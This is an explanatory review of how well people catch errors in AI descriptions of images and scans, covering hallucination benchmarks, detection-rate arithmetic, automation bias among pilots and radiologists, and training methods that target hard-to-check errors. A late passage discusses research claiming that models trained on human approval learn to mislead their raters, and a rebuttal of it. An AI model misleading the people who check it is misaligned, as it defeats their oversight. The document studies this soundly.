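# Human verification of AI claims about images, video and other perceptual content

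## What it takes to check a machine's claim about an image

A perceptual claim is a statement a machine makes about what an image, video or sound recording contains, such as a description, a label, an alert, a match or a transcript. People act on these claims. A doctor orders a biopsy because software marked a spot on a scan, and a blind person eats from a tin because a phone app read out the label. The person who receives a claim can verify it, by comparing it with the evidence itself or with another source that does not depend on the claim, or defer, by accepting it without verifying. Deference is often sensible, since most claims from a good system are right and nobody has time to recheck everything. The harm comes from wrong claims that nobody catches, and their number depends on the person and the setting as well as on the machine.

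*Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (Pang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) paired a photograph of a boat under a cloudy sky with a machine-written statement that the boat was wooden, which the picture does not support. One viewer in five noticed, and the median response took 2.3 seconds. Every viewer caught the false statement that the sky in the same scene was cloudless.

To catch the mistake about the boat, a person needs the photograph to compare with the sentence. They also need adequate eyesight, a sharp enough picture and some idea of how a wooden hull differs from a moulded one. Users who are blind, or whose vision is too low to make out the hull, cannot check the sentence even with the photograph. The person must also have time to look and a reason to do so. Finally, the claim must not already have shaped what the person sees, since someone who has just read "wooden"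 may see the hull as wooden.

Asking the same model again does not verify its claim, because both answers depend on the same source, but people do it anyway. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted false information in a chatbot's answers and logged how 77 people worked with it on text tasks. Some of the people who accepted the most falsehoods had hesitated, asked the chatbot a follow-up question, and then adopted its answer.

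The cloudless sky is an obvious error, which most people catch quickly when they see the image, while the wooden boat is an elusive error, which most people miss or catch only with effort. Pang and colleagues counted an error as obvious if at least four of five viewers found it, and as elusive if no more than two did, or if three did but slowly.

### How a model gets from a picture to a sentence

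Descriptions like the one of the boat come from a multimodal model, a language model that takes images, video or sound as input and answers in text. Typically, the software cuts the picture into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. A single network processes these lists together with the words of the user's instruction. The network then calculates how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next, picks one, adds it to the answer and repeats the calculation. Each new piece of text therefore depends on the picture, the instruction and the text so far.

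The network acquired those probabilities in training, from enormous numbers of images and texts, and they reflect both what the patches show and what usually goes with a scene of this kind. Most of the time the two agree, and the learned expectation is useful, for instance in naming a bicycle half hidden behind a wall. Where the picture is unclear or unusual, expectation can supply the word on its own. The result is a hallucination: a detail in the model's output that the image or recording does not support. It sounds plausible because it is what such a picture would normally contain. "Wooden" is a decent guess for a small boat. Nothing in the sentence marks which words rest on the image and which on expectation, a point that Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) make in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*

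Expectation alone can even lead a model to describe an image it never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models questions about images without attaching any. Averaged over 20 subject areas, every model they tested confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Singla and colleagues found that models do use the images they receive. They gave six freely downloadable models the same questions with and without the image. On the easiest set, the models got 40% to 69% right with the image and only 5% to 9% without it.

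*MissingBench-Verified* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests models on photographs edited to contradict expectations. Each shows a familiar object with one essential part erased, mostly by an image-editing model. A drinking fountain lost its drain holes, and an aircraft lost its horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail). Human reviewers discarded the edits that failed or looked unnatural, which left 118 images. Ten models had to say whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. They were right 93% to 98% of the time on the untouched photographs. On the edited ones, where the correct answer was "not visible", they scored between 44% and 75%, and four of the ten were wrong more often than right.

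The models made different kinds of errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the lowest scorer, chose "hard to see" for 40% of the edited images and "clearly visible" for 16%. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored slightly better overall but chose "clearly visible" for 52%. Wrongly answering "hard to see" is less dangerous for a person checking the output, because it gives them a reason to look again.

Guo and colleagues also tried several remedies, with modest results:

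- They supplied a simulated detector result reporting that the part was absent. When it came before the model's first answer, the best improvement was 17 points. When it came afterwards, one model reached 82%, and all the others stayed below 77%.
- They let GPT-5.2 reason for longer, which brought no improvement.
- They gave three models tools to crop and enhance the image, and none gained much more than four points. One model cropped in on the place where the stabiliser should have been, obtained a picture that plainly lacked one, and put the absence down to the cropping.

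The test is small and uses cases chosen as likely to provoke the failure, so its percentages don't estimate how often models invent parts in ordinary photographs. Newer models may also do better. But the test shows why people have trouble catching these errors. The model's answer matches what aircraft usually look like, and a checker who has seen many aircraft expects the same thing.

### Alerts and scores

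Plenty of software makes claims about images without writing a sentence. *The message matters*, a paper on how software marks affect people reading mammograms, explains that detection programs place a conspicuous mark over breast tissue to show where a suspicious feature may be. The mark amounts to a claim that something at that spot could be cancer. A gun alert from a camera system is a similar claim. A face recognition system returns a score for how similar two images are. This score is not the probability that the images show the same person, which also depends on how many faces the system searched and whether the right person was among them.

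An alert usually also depends on a score and a threshold that someone has chosen. Guo and colleagues ran two object detectors on their images. At its default threshold, one of them, OWLv2, found the part in 47% of the original photographs and correctly reported nothing in 84% of the edited ones. These figures are its sensitivity, the share of real cases that a system finds, and its specificity, the share of normal cases that it correctly passes as normal. When the researchers lowered the threshold enough to raise sensitivity to 80%, specificity fell to 42%. At this lower threshold, the detector marked the water outlet in the edited picture of the drinking fountain as a drain hole.

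That mark was a false positive, a machine's report of something that is not there. A false negative is a machine's failure to report something that is there. When the machine reports something, it alerts the checker and shows where to look, but to catch a false negative, a person has to search the whole image as if there were no software.

### How many errors get through

The detection rate is the share of wrong claims that the person checking recognises as wrong. With it, the number of errors that slip past both machine and human is simple to work out:

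undetected errors = number of claims × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a model writes 1,000 image descriptions and 5% of them are wrong. If people catch 70% of these 50 errors, 15 get through. Now suppose a more accurate model gets only 3% wrong, but its errors are harder to spot and people catch 40% of them. Then 18 of its 30 errors get through, more than with the less accurate model. At a 40% detection rate, the second model would need an error rate of 2.5%, half the first model's, to let through only 15 errors.

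Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* that after training that rewarded only correct answers, a model made fewer errors, but the share of them that people caught fell from 70% to 60%. At those detection rates, the error rate has to fall by more than a quarter before fewer errors go uncaught. It fell by about two fifths on the study's test questions, so people probably missed fewer errors there after the training.

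### When looking is worth the trouble

A detection rate also presupposes that somebody looks. Whether looking is worthwhile depends on four quantities, and a check pays when

error probability × detection rate × loss > cost of looking

where the loss is what it costs to act on a wrong claim. Say that acting on a wrong description wastes ten minutes, that a look at the photograph takes 12 seconds, and that a person who looks catches 70% of errors. With a model that is wrong 5% of the time, one look saves 0.05 × 0.7 × 600 = 21 seconds on average, which is more than the 12 it costs. As the model improves, the saving shrinks. The last column below shows how many errors get through if people look only when it pays.

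| Error rate | Average saving from one look | Does a 12-second look pay? | Undetected errors per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21 seconds | Yes | 15 |
| 3% | 12.6 seconds | Just | 9 |
| 2% | 8.4 seconds | No | 20 |
| 1% | 4.2 seconds | No | 10 |

When the machine's error rate falls from 3% to 2%, more than twice as many errors get through, because people stop checking and catch none of them. Stopping makes sense for them, since at 2% checking all 1,000 descriptions would take 12,000 seconds and save only 8,400. The calculation goes wrong when one person does the checking and someone else bears the loss. If a missed error takes a full day of a stranger's time instead of ten minutes, checking saves more time than it takes until the error rate falls below about 1 in 5,000. A checker who counts only his own inconvenience will stop at a much higher error rate.

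The rule also gives people the least reason to look for the mistakes they would probably miss, because a low detection rate lowers the value of looking. For someone who cannot perceive the image, the detection rate is zero, so by this rule looking is never worthwhile.

The best evidence on whether people behave this way comes from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They ran five experiments in which 731 people had to find the right exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI, whose accuracy was usually 80%. They measured overreliance, the percentage of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted, which is one minus the detection rate. When people saw only the AI's answer, overreliance was higher in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, as one would expect if checking takes more effort there. Highlighting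 the AI's proposed path on the maze made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it lowered overreliance in the largest. Describing the same path in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation, because the words took so much work to follow.

People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In a version where the highlighted path turned blue after it ran through a wall, none of the 15 people accepted a wrong answer.

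These results fit the rule. They suggest that an explanation helps to the extent that it makes the image easier to check. Checking was easier in these experiments than in most real settings, because the maze held all the evidence needed to settle the question and the highlighted path always accurately showed where the AI had gone wrong. A multimodal model's explanation of a photograph can itself contain hallucinations. Liu and colleagues also point out that chatbots quickly produce large amounts of fluent text, which takes more work to verify and tempts readers to mistake fluency for accuracy.

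### Rare errors

Vasconcelos and colleagues did not test what happens when errors become rare. Research on visual search, in which people look for a target among other items, comes closer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an earlier finding by Wolfe and colleagues that people missed 30% of targets when a target appeared in 1% of images, compared with 7% when one appeared in 50%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports similar increases across a wide range of tasks, and notes that radiologists and airport security officers show much the same pattern as novices.

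The older of the two main explanations is that people remain about as able to tell a target from its surroundings but start to demand more evidence before they report one. Feedback seems to contribute to this shift, because in several of the studies that Caruso and colleagues review, it appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. After a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers, they learn to expect nothing. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation, that people's attention wanders. In that study, 60 people searched for a letter T among Ls without feedback, and after a quarter of the searches they reported whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, wandering attention accounted for the majority of the effect. Both explanations could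 be true, each under different conditions.

These people were searching for objects, not for mistakes in a machine's claims, so the effect may not carry over to checking AI output. If it does, the two rates in the formula for undetected errors are linked, and the detection rate falls as the error rate does. A better model could still leave fewer errors undetected. With Wolfe's figures, 1,000 images produce 35 misses when half contain a target and three when 1% do, so misses fall about twelvefold when targets become 50 times rarer.

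### Following the machine against the evidence

People can also have the evidence in front of them, be able to read it, and still follow the machine's suggestion over their own reading. This tendency is called automation bias. The term comes from aviation research of the 1990s, when computers were taking over more of the monitoring of flights. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used it for the errors pilots make when they rely on automated cues instead of looking for information themselves. They distinguished omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, from commission errors, where a person follows a wrong prompt without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

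*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed a simplified flight task with gauges and a map on the screen. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was not. The aid did not announce six of the events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions.

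Blind faith is a poor explanation for this, because the students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, when it was really 94%. The aid improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it. But it also created a kind of mistake that hardly occurred without it.

Professional pilots did no better in a simulator. Virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire, and the pilots said in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose one.

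Mosier and colleagues found that when pilots explained their decisions, they tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there. Asking such a person afterwards whether they checked will not reveal much, because the machine's claim has already led them to remember evidence for it. Making pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

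One possible defence against over-reliance is to show the machine's claim only after the person has made an initial decision. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites experiments in which people relied too heavily on a detection program's marks, and did so more when the marks were on the image from the start than when they appeared after that decision. Deciding first keeps the person's reading independent of the claim, but it also means examining every image in full, which loses any time the software might have saved.

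## People checking short statements against a photograph

Checking is close to its easiest when a sighted person has an everyday photograph and one short sentence about it, because the evidence is in plain view and the sentence usually concerns familiar things. In two studies from April and November 2026, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai measured how many errors people catch under these conditions. The example of the boat with the "wooden" hull comes from this work.

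### Sorting errors by how many people catch them

For the April study, Pang and colleagues needed the kind of false statements a model would make. They took photographs from AMBER, a public collection for testing models on hallucination, and told a multimodal model to describe everything in them, including materials, shades of colour and exact numbers of objects. They forbade answers such as "unclear" and told the model to fill any gaps with bold guesses. The team prepared short statements from this material, and experts checked them against the photographs. Each false statement contained exactly one wrong word.

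Forty volunteers aged 18 to 60 then had 15 seconds per photograph to identify the wrong word in the statement, or to move on if they thought the statement was correct. Five people judged each photograph-statement pair, producing 4,470 responses. This is a stricter test than a yes-or-no question, because a viewer who guesses that a statement is wrong will rarely identify the wrong word by luck.

An error usually counted as obvious or elusive depending on how many of the five viewers found it. If exactly three did, it was elusive if the median time exceeded 12 seconds, and otherwise it belonged to neither group. The published dataset has 351 obvious errors, 219 elusive ones and 689 correct statements. Elusive errors make up 38% of the two error groups, but that share depends heavily on the instruction given to the model. A model that has to guess at materials will make many mistakes about them,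 and ordinary descriptions may contain fewer such mistakes.

Most people accepted the word "wooden" for the boat's hull almost at once, so a longer time limit would probably not have helped them. Extra time is more likely to help with the errors that three viewers found after a slow search. The elusive group contains both kinds of error, although people need a reason to look for the first kind and enough time to search for the second.

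With only five viewers, the label on any single error is also rough. Suppose 60% of people would catch an error. In a random group of five, four or more will catch it about 34% of the time, and two or fewer about 32% of the time, so the same error could easily get either label. Averages over hundreds of errors are much more reliable.

The November dataset is larger, with 65 volunteers and 2,728 items, of which 1,114 contain obvious errors, 715 contain elusive errors and 899 contain none. Five people again judged each item, this time within 20 seconds. Pang and colleagues found that moving the 12-second cutoff anywhere between 8 and 16 seconds changed the labels of fewer than 5% of the errors. They report that 80% of viewers caught the cloudless sky error, whereas the April study reported that all of them did, but the error counts as obvious at either rate.

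It is harder to say what makes an error elusive. When the team sorted the decisive words in the November data into six types by meaning, the obvious and elusive errors contained nearly the same mix. Both groups include wrong objects, for example. In a photograph of a boy and a goose, every viewer rejected a toy gun that was not there, but only 40% objected when the statement called a pacifier a blue candy. These results complicate the team's April account, which described obvious errors as contradictions in the scene as a whole and elusive ones as mistakes about small attributes, materials and local relations.

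A likely difference is that the candy, like the wooden hull, replaces something that is in the picture and looks roughly right, while the gun corresponds to nothing. If so, a rule such as "always check the colours" would not protect people, because they can miss errors in any kind of detail as long as the wrong word suits the scene.

### Adjusting the model's internal state

The April study also tried to reduce each type of error without retraining the model. A model's internal state at any point is a long list of numbers. Pang and colleagues recorded these numbers while the model processed false statements of one type, averaged them, and subtracted the average for correct statements. The result is a direction in the model's internal state that goes with that type of error. While the model ran, they then removed the part of its state that lay along this direction:

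new state = state − α × (state · direction) × direction

The direction has length one, the dot product measures how much of the state lies along it, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. The team computed one direction for obvious errors and another for elusive ones. They tested both on three small open models, whose task was to classify a statement as matching a photograph or not.

All three models became less likely to give wrong verdicts on false statements. With the direction for obvious errors, the probability of a wrong verdict in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B fell by 35 percentage points on obvious errors and 27 on elusive ones. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it fell by 32 and 25 points, but mostly because the model answered "uncertain" more often, with little increase in correct verdicts.

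Pang and colleagues conclude that the two directions affect different errors and would let developers control how easy a model's errors are to check. The support is mixed. At the settings they selected, whichever direction worked better on a model's obvious errors also worked better on its elusive ones. The test involved only models, so nobody yet knows whether people would catch more of an adjusted model's errors.

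### Training a model to avoid errors that people miss

In November, the team turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Their ordinary version works as follows:

1. The model writes eight answers to a question about a photograph.
2. A program compares each answer with a correct one that people have reviewed. If the wording differs, another model judges the answer with the photograph in view.
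3. Right answers score higher than wrong ones, whatever the question.
4. Training skips a question if all eight answers were right or all were wrong, since there is nothing to choose between them. For other questions, it makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

This treats a mistake about the hull like a mistake about the sky. To change that, Pang and colleagues gave each question a weight, equal to one minus the share of people who had judged it correctly. The wooden hull gets a weight of 0.8, because only 20% of viewers caught it, and the cloudless sky gets 0.2. The model's risk is then the average, over all questions with human judgments, of

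weight × share of the model's answers that are wrong

Training aims for the highest accuracy that keeps this risk within a fixed budget. It does so through the reward:

reward for a right answer = 1

reward for a wrong answer = −penalty × weight

The penalty rises while the model's recent risk is above the budget and falls when the risk drops below it. With a penalty of 0.5, a wrong answer about the hull loses the model 0.4 points and a wrong answer about the sky loses it 0.1. A right answer therefore scores 1.4 points more than a wrong one on the hull, but only 1.1 more on the sky. With a budget of zero, the penalty would never fall, and in the team's tests accuracy on hard-to-check questions was three to five points lower than with a moderate budget.

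The weight depends on the question, not on which wrong answer the model gives, so the model gets no credit for making its mistakes easy to spot. The only effect is that a correct answer counts for more on questions where people are poor checkers.

The team had three versions of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B describe the same images and collected 100 sentences with errors from each. Ten people then judged whether each sentence matched its photograph, without knowing which version produced it. The accuracy figures below come from separate test questions.

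| | Before training | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all test questions | 60.7% | 77.3% | 79.0% |
| Accuracy on questions with obvious errors | 53.4% | 80.6% | 82.0% |
| Accuracy on questions with elusive errors | 32.7% | 56.8% | 65.1% |
| Wrong sentences that people caught | 70% | 60% | 77.2% |
| Average time per wrong sentence | 12.4 seconds | 13.2 seconds | 11.8 seconds |

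People caught a smaller share of the model's errors after ordinary training than before it. After training with the penalty, they caught the largest share, and the model was also at its most accurate. If these detection rates also held for the test questions, the formula for undetected errors would give 118 per 1,000 answers before training, 91 after ordinary training and 48 after training with the penalty.

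Sentences differ greatly in difficulty, so each detection rate could shift by as much as nine points either way depending on which 100 sentences were in the set. Chance may therefore explain part of the fall from 70% to 60%, and part of the gap between 70% and 77.2%. It is less likely to explain the 17-point gap between the two trained versions.

The absolute detection rates are also hard to interpret. There were only ten correct sentences for every 100 wrong ones, and the rates leave out how often people rejected a correct one, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 100%. This should matter less for the comparison between versions, since the raters did not know which version they were judging.

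People outside the laboratory would probably catch fewer errors. The volunteers knew they were looking for mistakes, and nearly every sentence had one. Someone using a model to caption holiday photographs is focused on other things and encounters far fewer errors, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. On the other hand, the model that wrote these descriptions was again instructed to "make bold inferences" about anything blurry or ambiguous. A model allowed to express uncertainty would probably make fewer mistakes like the wooden hull. The model is also small and much weaker than the leading models in use at the end of 2026.

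### Whether training creates elusive errors

The fall in detection after ordinary training may have happened because the model learned to make subtler mistakes, or because training removed obvious mistakes faster than subtle ones, so that subtle ones made up a larger share of those left.

The model's error rate fell from 46.6% to 19.4% on questions with obvious errors, a relative drop of 58%, and from 67.3% to 43.2% on questions with elusive errors, a relative drop of 36%. Because elusive errors, which are hard to check, fell by a smaller proportion, they would rise from 48% to 59% of the model's wrong answers in a set of questions with the dataset's proportions.

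The study's risk score can be used to estimate how much this shift should affect detection. Dividing the risk by the model's error rate on the same questions gives the share of its errors that people would miss if each were as hard to catch as the corresponding error in the dataset. Before training, the risk was 0.232 and the error rate 54.7%, so people would miss 42% of the errors and catch 58%. After ordinary training, the risk was 0.146 and the error rate 28.7%, so people would catch 49%. The changed mix alone would therefore lower detection by nine percentage points, compared with the ten-point drop observed among the ten raters. The same calculation for the study's two other models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gives drops of about seven and three points.

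So the simplest explanation is that training failed to remove the errors that are hard to spot. The calculation cannot rule out that training also created some, because it applies people's success on the dataset items to sentences the model wrote freely. A model can also give a subtly wrong answer to an easy question. To settle this, someone would have to track individual details through training and count how often the model replaced a correct statement with a plausible false one.

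The same reasoning does not explain the result for training with the penalty. The risk was 0.118 and the error rate 24.6%, so we would expect from the mix that people would catch 52% of the errors, only three points more than after ordinary training. The raters caught 77.2%. Perhaps the penalty changed how the model describes things in ways that the test questions don't capture, or perhaps the 100 sentences happened to be easy. Until someone repeats the experiment, there is better evidence that the penalty reduces the number of hard-to-check errors than that it makes the remaining ones easier for people to see.

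This kind of training also gives little reason to expect deliberate-looking deception, because the reward depended on a reference answer and a model gained nothing by fooling people. The incentive is different when people's approval is the reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2025 conference paper, describes experiments on text and code in which people had three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers. After training on human feedback, the model was better at convincing them that it was right, but no better at the tasks.

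That evidence has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy for the model to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They do not dispute that rewarding a model for human approval gives it an incentive to mislead people.

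### Showing people where to look

A model can also make checking easier by marking the part of the image that a sentence is about. In *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning*, Sarch, Saha and colleagues (2025) trained a model to attach a position in the image to each step of its reasoning. To test the result, they drew a blue circle at that position and showed people the image with the sentence.

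In 72.8% of cases, people judged that the circle touched the right region. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how much the circle helped them understand what the sentence referred to. These ratings averaged 3.81 when the circle was in the right place and 2.26 when it was not, so people evidently often noticed a misplaced circle and found it unhelpful. But Sarch and colleagues did not ask them whether the sentences were true, so the ratings don't show how often people would detect a false one. A well-placed circle could make a false sentence more believable.

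The closest thing to a detection test comes from work on scanned documents. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that first highlights the areas of a page relevant to a question, then draws a box around the predicted location of the answer, and finally reads the answer from the box alone. The box therefore shows what the model used. Many other systems add a highlight after the model has answered, and that highlight may have little to do with how the model reached the answer.

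Seventeen people, most of them students, saw six answers from this model together with the highlights and the box. They rejected the wrong answers 91% of the time and accepted the right ones 88% of the time. They did better than participants in the Fudan studies, but only two of the six answers were wrong, and the study had no comparison group without the box. Documents are also easier to check than photographs, because the correct answer is usually printed on the page.

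Two of the model's mistakes show how a box can help. In one, the model gave the total of a bill as $1,000.00 and put the box on a part of the page with no readable text. The correct total was $262.05. Anyone who sees the empty box has good reason to reject the answer without searching the page. In the other, the model drew the box around the correct figure, 10,596, but read it as 10,646. The box shows the user where the digits are, but the user still has to compare them.

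Restricting the model to the box also made it less accurate. On the larger of two test sets, it got 61% of answers exactly right, compared with 80% for a standard model that could use the whole page. People would have to catch considerably more of its errors for the restriction to be worthwhile.

A box on a photograph would probably help most with details that are small or hard to find. This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where highlighting the path made a clear difference only in the largest mazes. A box around the hull of the boat would do little, because viewers already know where the hull is but struggle to tell what it is made of. A box is also useless without the picture, unlike the quality scores in *Believing without Seeing* (2025), which are meant for people who must judge an answer without seeing the image.

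### Sighted people editing a model's descriptions

People who write descriptions for blind audiences now often start from a model's draft. They can see the picture or video, but they are trying to finish a description, not to earn points for finding mistakes.

*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 beginners who wrote audio descriptions, the spoken narration that tells blind viewers what is happening in a video. Each participant wrote one description from scratch and edited two kinds of draft by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers produced one kind by only asking the model to describe the scene, and the other by also giving it professional guidelines, the video's dialogue and the descriptions of earlier scenes.

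The better drafts saved time and effort, and the poorer ones led people to delete and rewrite more. In both cases the editors added missing information and adjusted the timing. But the wording of a draft could influence what they wrote next, and they did not always correct subtle inaccuracies. Do and colleagues were studying how people edit, and video is harder to check than a still image, so these results do not give a detection rate for photographs. They do suggest that subtle errors also survive when a sighted person goes through the text line by line. A good draft may even make these errors more likely to survive, since an editor who finds little to rewrite has less reason to watch the scene again.

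People with experience describing images are not always cautious about AI either. *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures* (2026) covers university staff who used AI to help describe figures from research papers. Some were wary of relying on it too much and others were not, possibly because they had little experience with AI. The study recommends training such staff to use AI and making them responsible for assessing what it writes. When they or the volunteer describers miss an error, it reaches readers and viewers who cannot compare the description with the picture.

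## Radiologists shown wrong suggestions by detection software

A radiologist reading a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, can see the original images and has years of training in interpreting them. Screening usually produces four images, two of each breast from different angles. The radiologist looks for lumps, specks of calcium and distorted tissue, and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. In many European programmes two people read every mammogram, and any case that either of them flags is settled by discussion.

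Detection software outlines suspicious regions on the same images and usually scores each one. A higher score means a more suspicious region, but Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads*, warns trainees that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer.

### Following a wrong category

Research on wrong suggestions usually starts from *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 study led from University Hospital Cologne. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks, which helps doctors decide what to do next. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had prepared. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust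 the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Right category after a correct suggestion | Right category after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the suggestion was correct. Experience made a clear difference only when it was wrong, and even then the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half right. They had been in the job for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. If one suggestion in 50 were wrong, overall accuracy at these rates would be 78.5% for the inexperienced group and 81.6% for the very experienced one, so a hospital could easily overlook how much worse its junior staff do when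 the suggestion is wrong.

The table does not show how much the wrong suggestions reduced accuracy, because the radiologists never read the mammograms without AI. Correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the middle column, and the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder. Naming the exact category is also a strict test, since neighbouring categories can lead to the same next step. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the AI's error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

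A smaller experiment in Milan, led by Pesapane, did include a round without AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of a real system's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the altered advice before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings. When they recorded their own reading first, they changed a correct reading to match the altered advice in 61 of 180.

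Deciding before seeing the advice therefore gave little protection. The comparison may even overstate the benefit, because some of the 65 wrong readings might have been wrong without any advice, whereas all 61 had been right before the radiologists saw the advice. Heatmaps, which colour the areas that most influenced the system, seemed to help more, and the counts fell to 32 and 31. But the radiologists saw the heatmaps on their third pass through the same mammograms, so practice may have contributed.

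Some of the effect of wrong suggestions may have little to do with their coming from software. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

### Cancers the software did not mark

In Cologne and Milan, the readers always received a stated opinion they could dispute. Software that only marks regions can also fail by leaving a cancer unmarked. A University of Nottingham study, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, tested what happens when it does.

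*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the UK's NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They first read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with commercial software from Lunit, which outlined every region that scored at least 10 out of 100. The software had missed the cancer in 14 of the 40 mammograms that showed it, and had marked at least one region on 14 of the 20 normal ones.

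On the 14 cancers the software missed, readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The typical reader found 10 of these cancers alone, but only five or six with the software. On the 14 normal mammograms the software wrongly flagged, median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, so the typical reader correctly passed three alone and five or six with the software. Neither change is likely to be due to chance, although each is based on 14 mammograms and ten readers.

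The differences in eye tracking were much smaller. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. Over a 25-second reading, that is 11 fixations instead of about 12. On the false alarms, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it.

Taib and colleagues, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), conclude that readers missed cancers because they searched less when the software failed to highlight the right area. But one fixation fewer seems too small a change to explain why readers missed nearly half of the cancers they had found on their own. The number of fixations per second also can't show whether they looked at the tumour. Some may have looked at it and judged it harmless because the software had not marked it. If so, telling readers to search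 more thoroughly would not help much.

The order of the rounds is another difficulty, because everyone read without AI first and with AI second. If readers had become less willing to recall women by the second round, they would have found fewer cancers and passed more normal mammograms, which is the pattern the study found. Memory is a less likely explanation, since remembering a case should help a reader find the cancer again. The team reports that gaze changed only where the software was wrong, which is some evidence against a general change between rounds, though the differences are tiny. Having half the readers start with AI would have dealt with the problem.

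### False alarms

Surprisingly, false alarms made the Nottingham readers more accurate, possibly because a mark with a low score can reassure a worried reader. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces a normal mammogram on which the software marked three regions, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall this woman when they read her mammogram without the marks, but only two did with the marks on screen. The study counted even marks with such low scores as false alarms, so the result doesn't show that readers would resist a false mark with a score of 90.

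A false mark shows readers where to look, so they can check it, but readers who get used to dismissing marks will dismiss some correct ones. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with nearly 55,000 women, showed signs of this. Software read each mammogram alongside two radiologists, and a panel of radiologists decided whom to recall. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the panel recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the software had flagged, compared with 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. Among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the software alone had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by one radiologist alone.

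About ten cancers were found for every 1,000 women the software flagged, and about five for every 1,000 the lone radiologist flagged, even though the panel recalled women flagged by the software only a third as often. The panel may have been too sceptical of the software or, as the researchers point out, the software may have flagged mammograms whose signs are less obvious to a radiologist. Only follow-up of the women the panel did not recall can show how many cancers it dismissed.

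Less experienced radiologists have more trouble with false alarms. In Cologne, they were the most likely to follow a suggestion that made a mammogram seem more suspicious than it was. Kim, Schramm and colleagues found a similar pattern in Munich with scans of blood vessels in the brain (*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, 2025). Nine radiologists checked 20 scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall that can burst and cause a dangerous bleed), with and without a commercial detection program. Each read half of the scans with AI in the first session and the other half with AI in the second, at least four weeks later, so the order of the sessions could not favour reading with or without AI.

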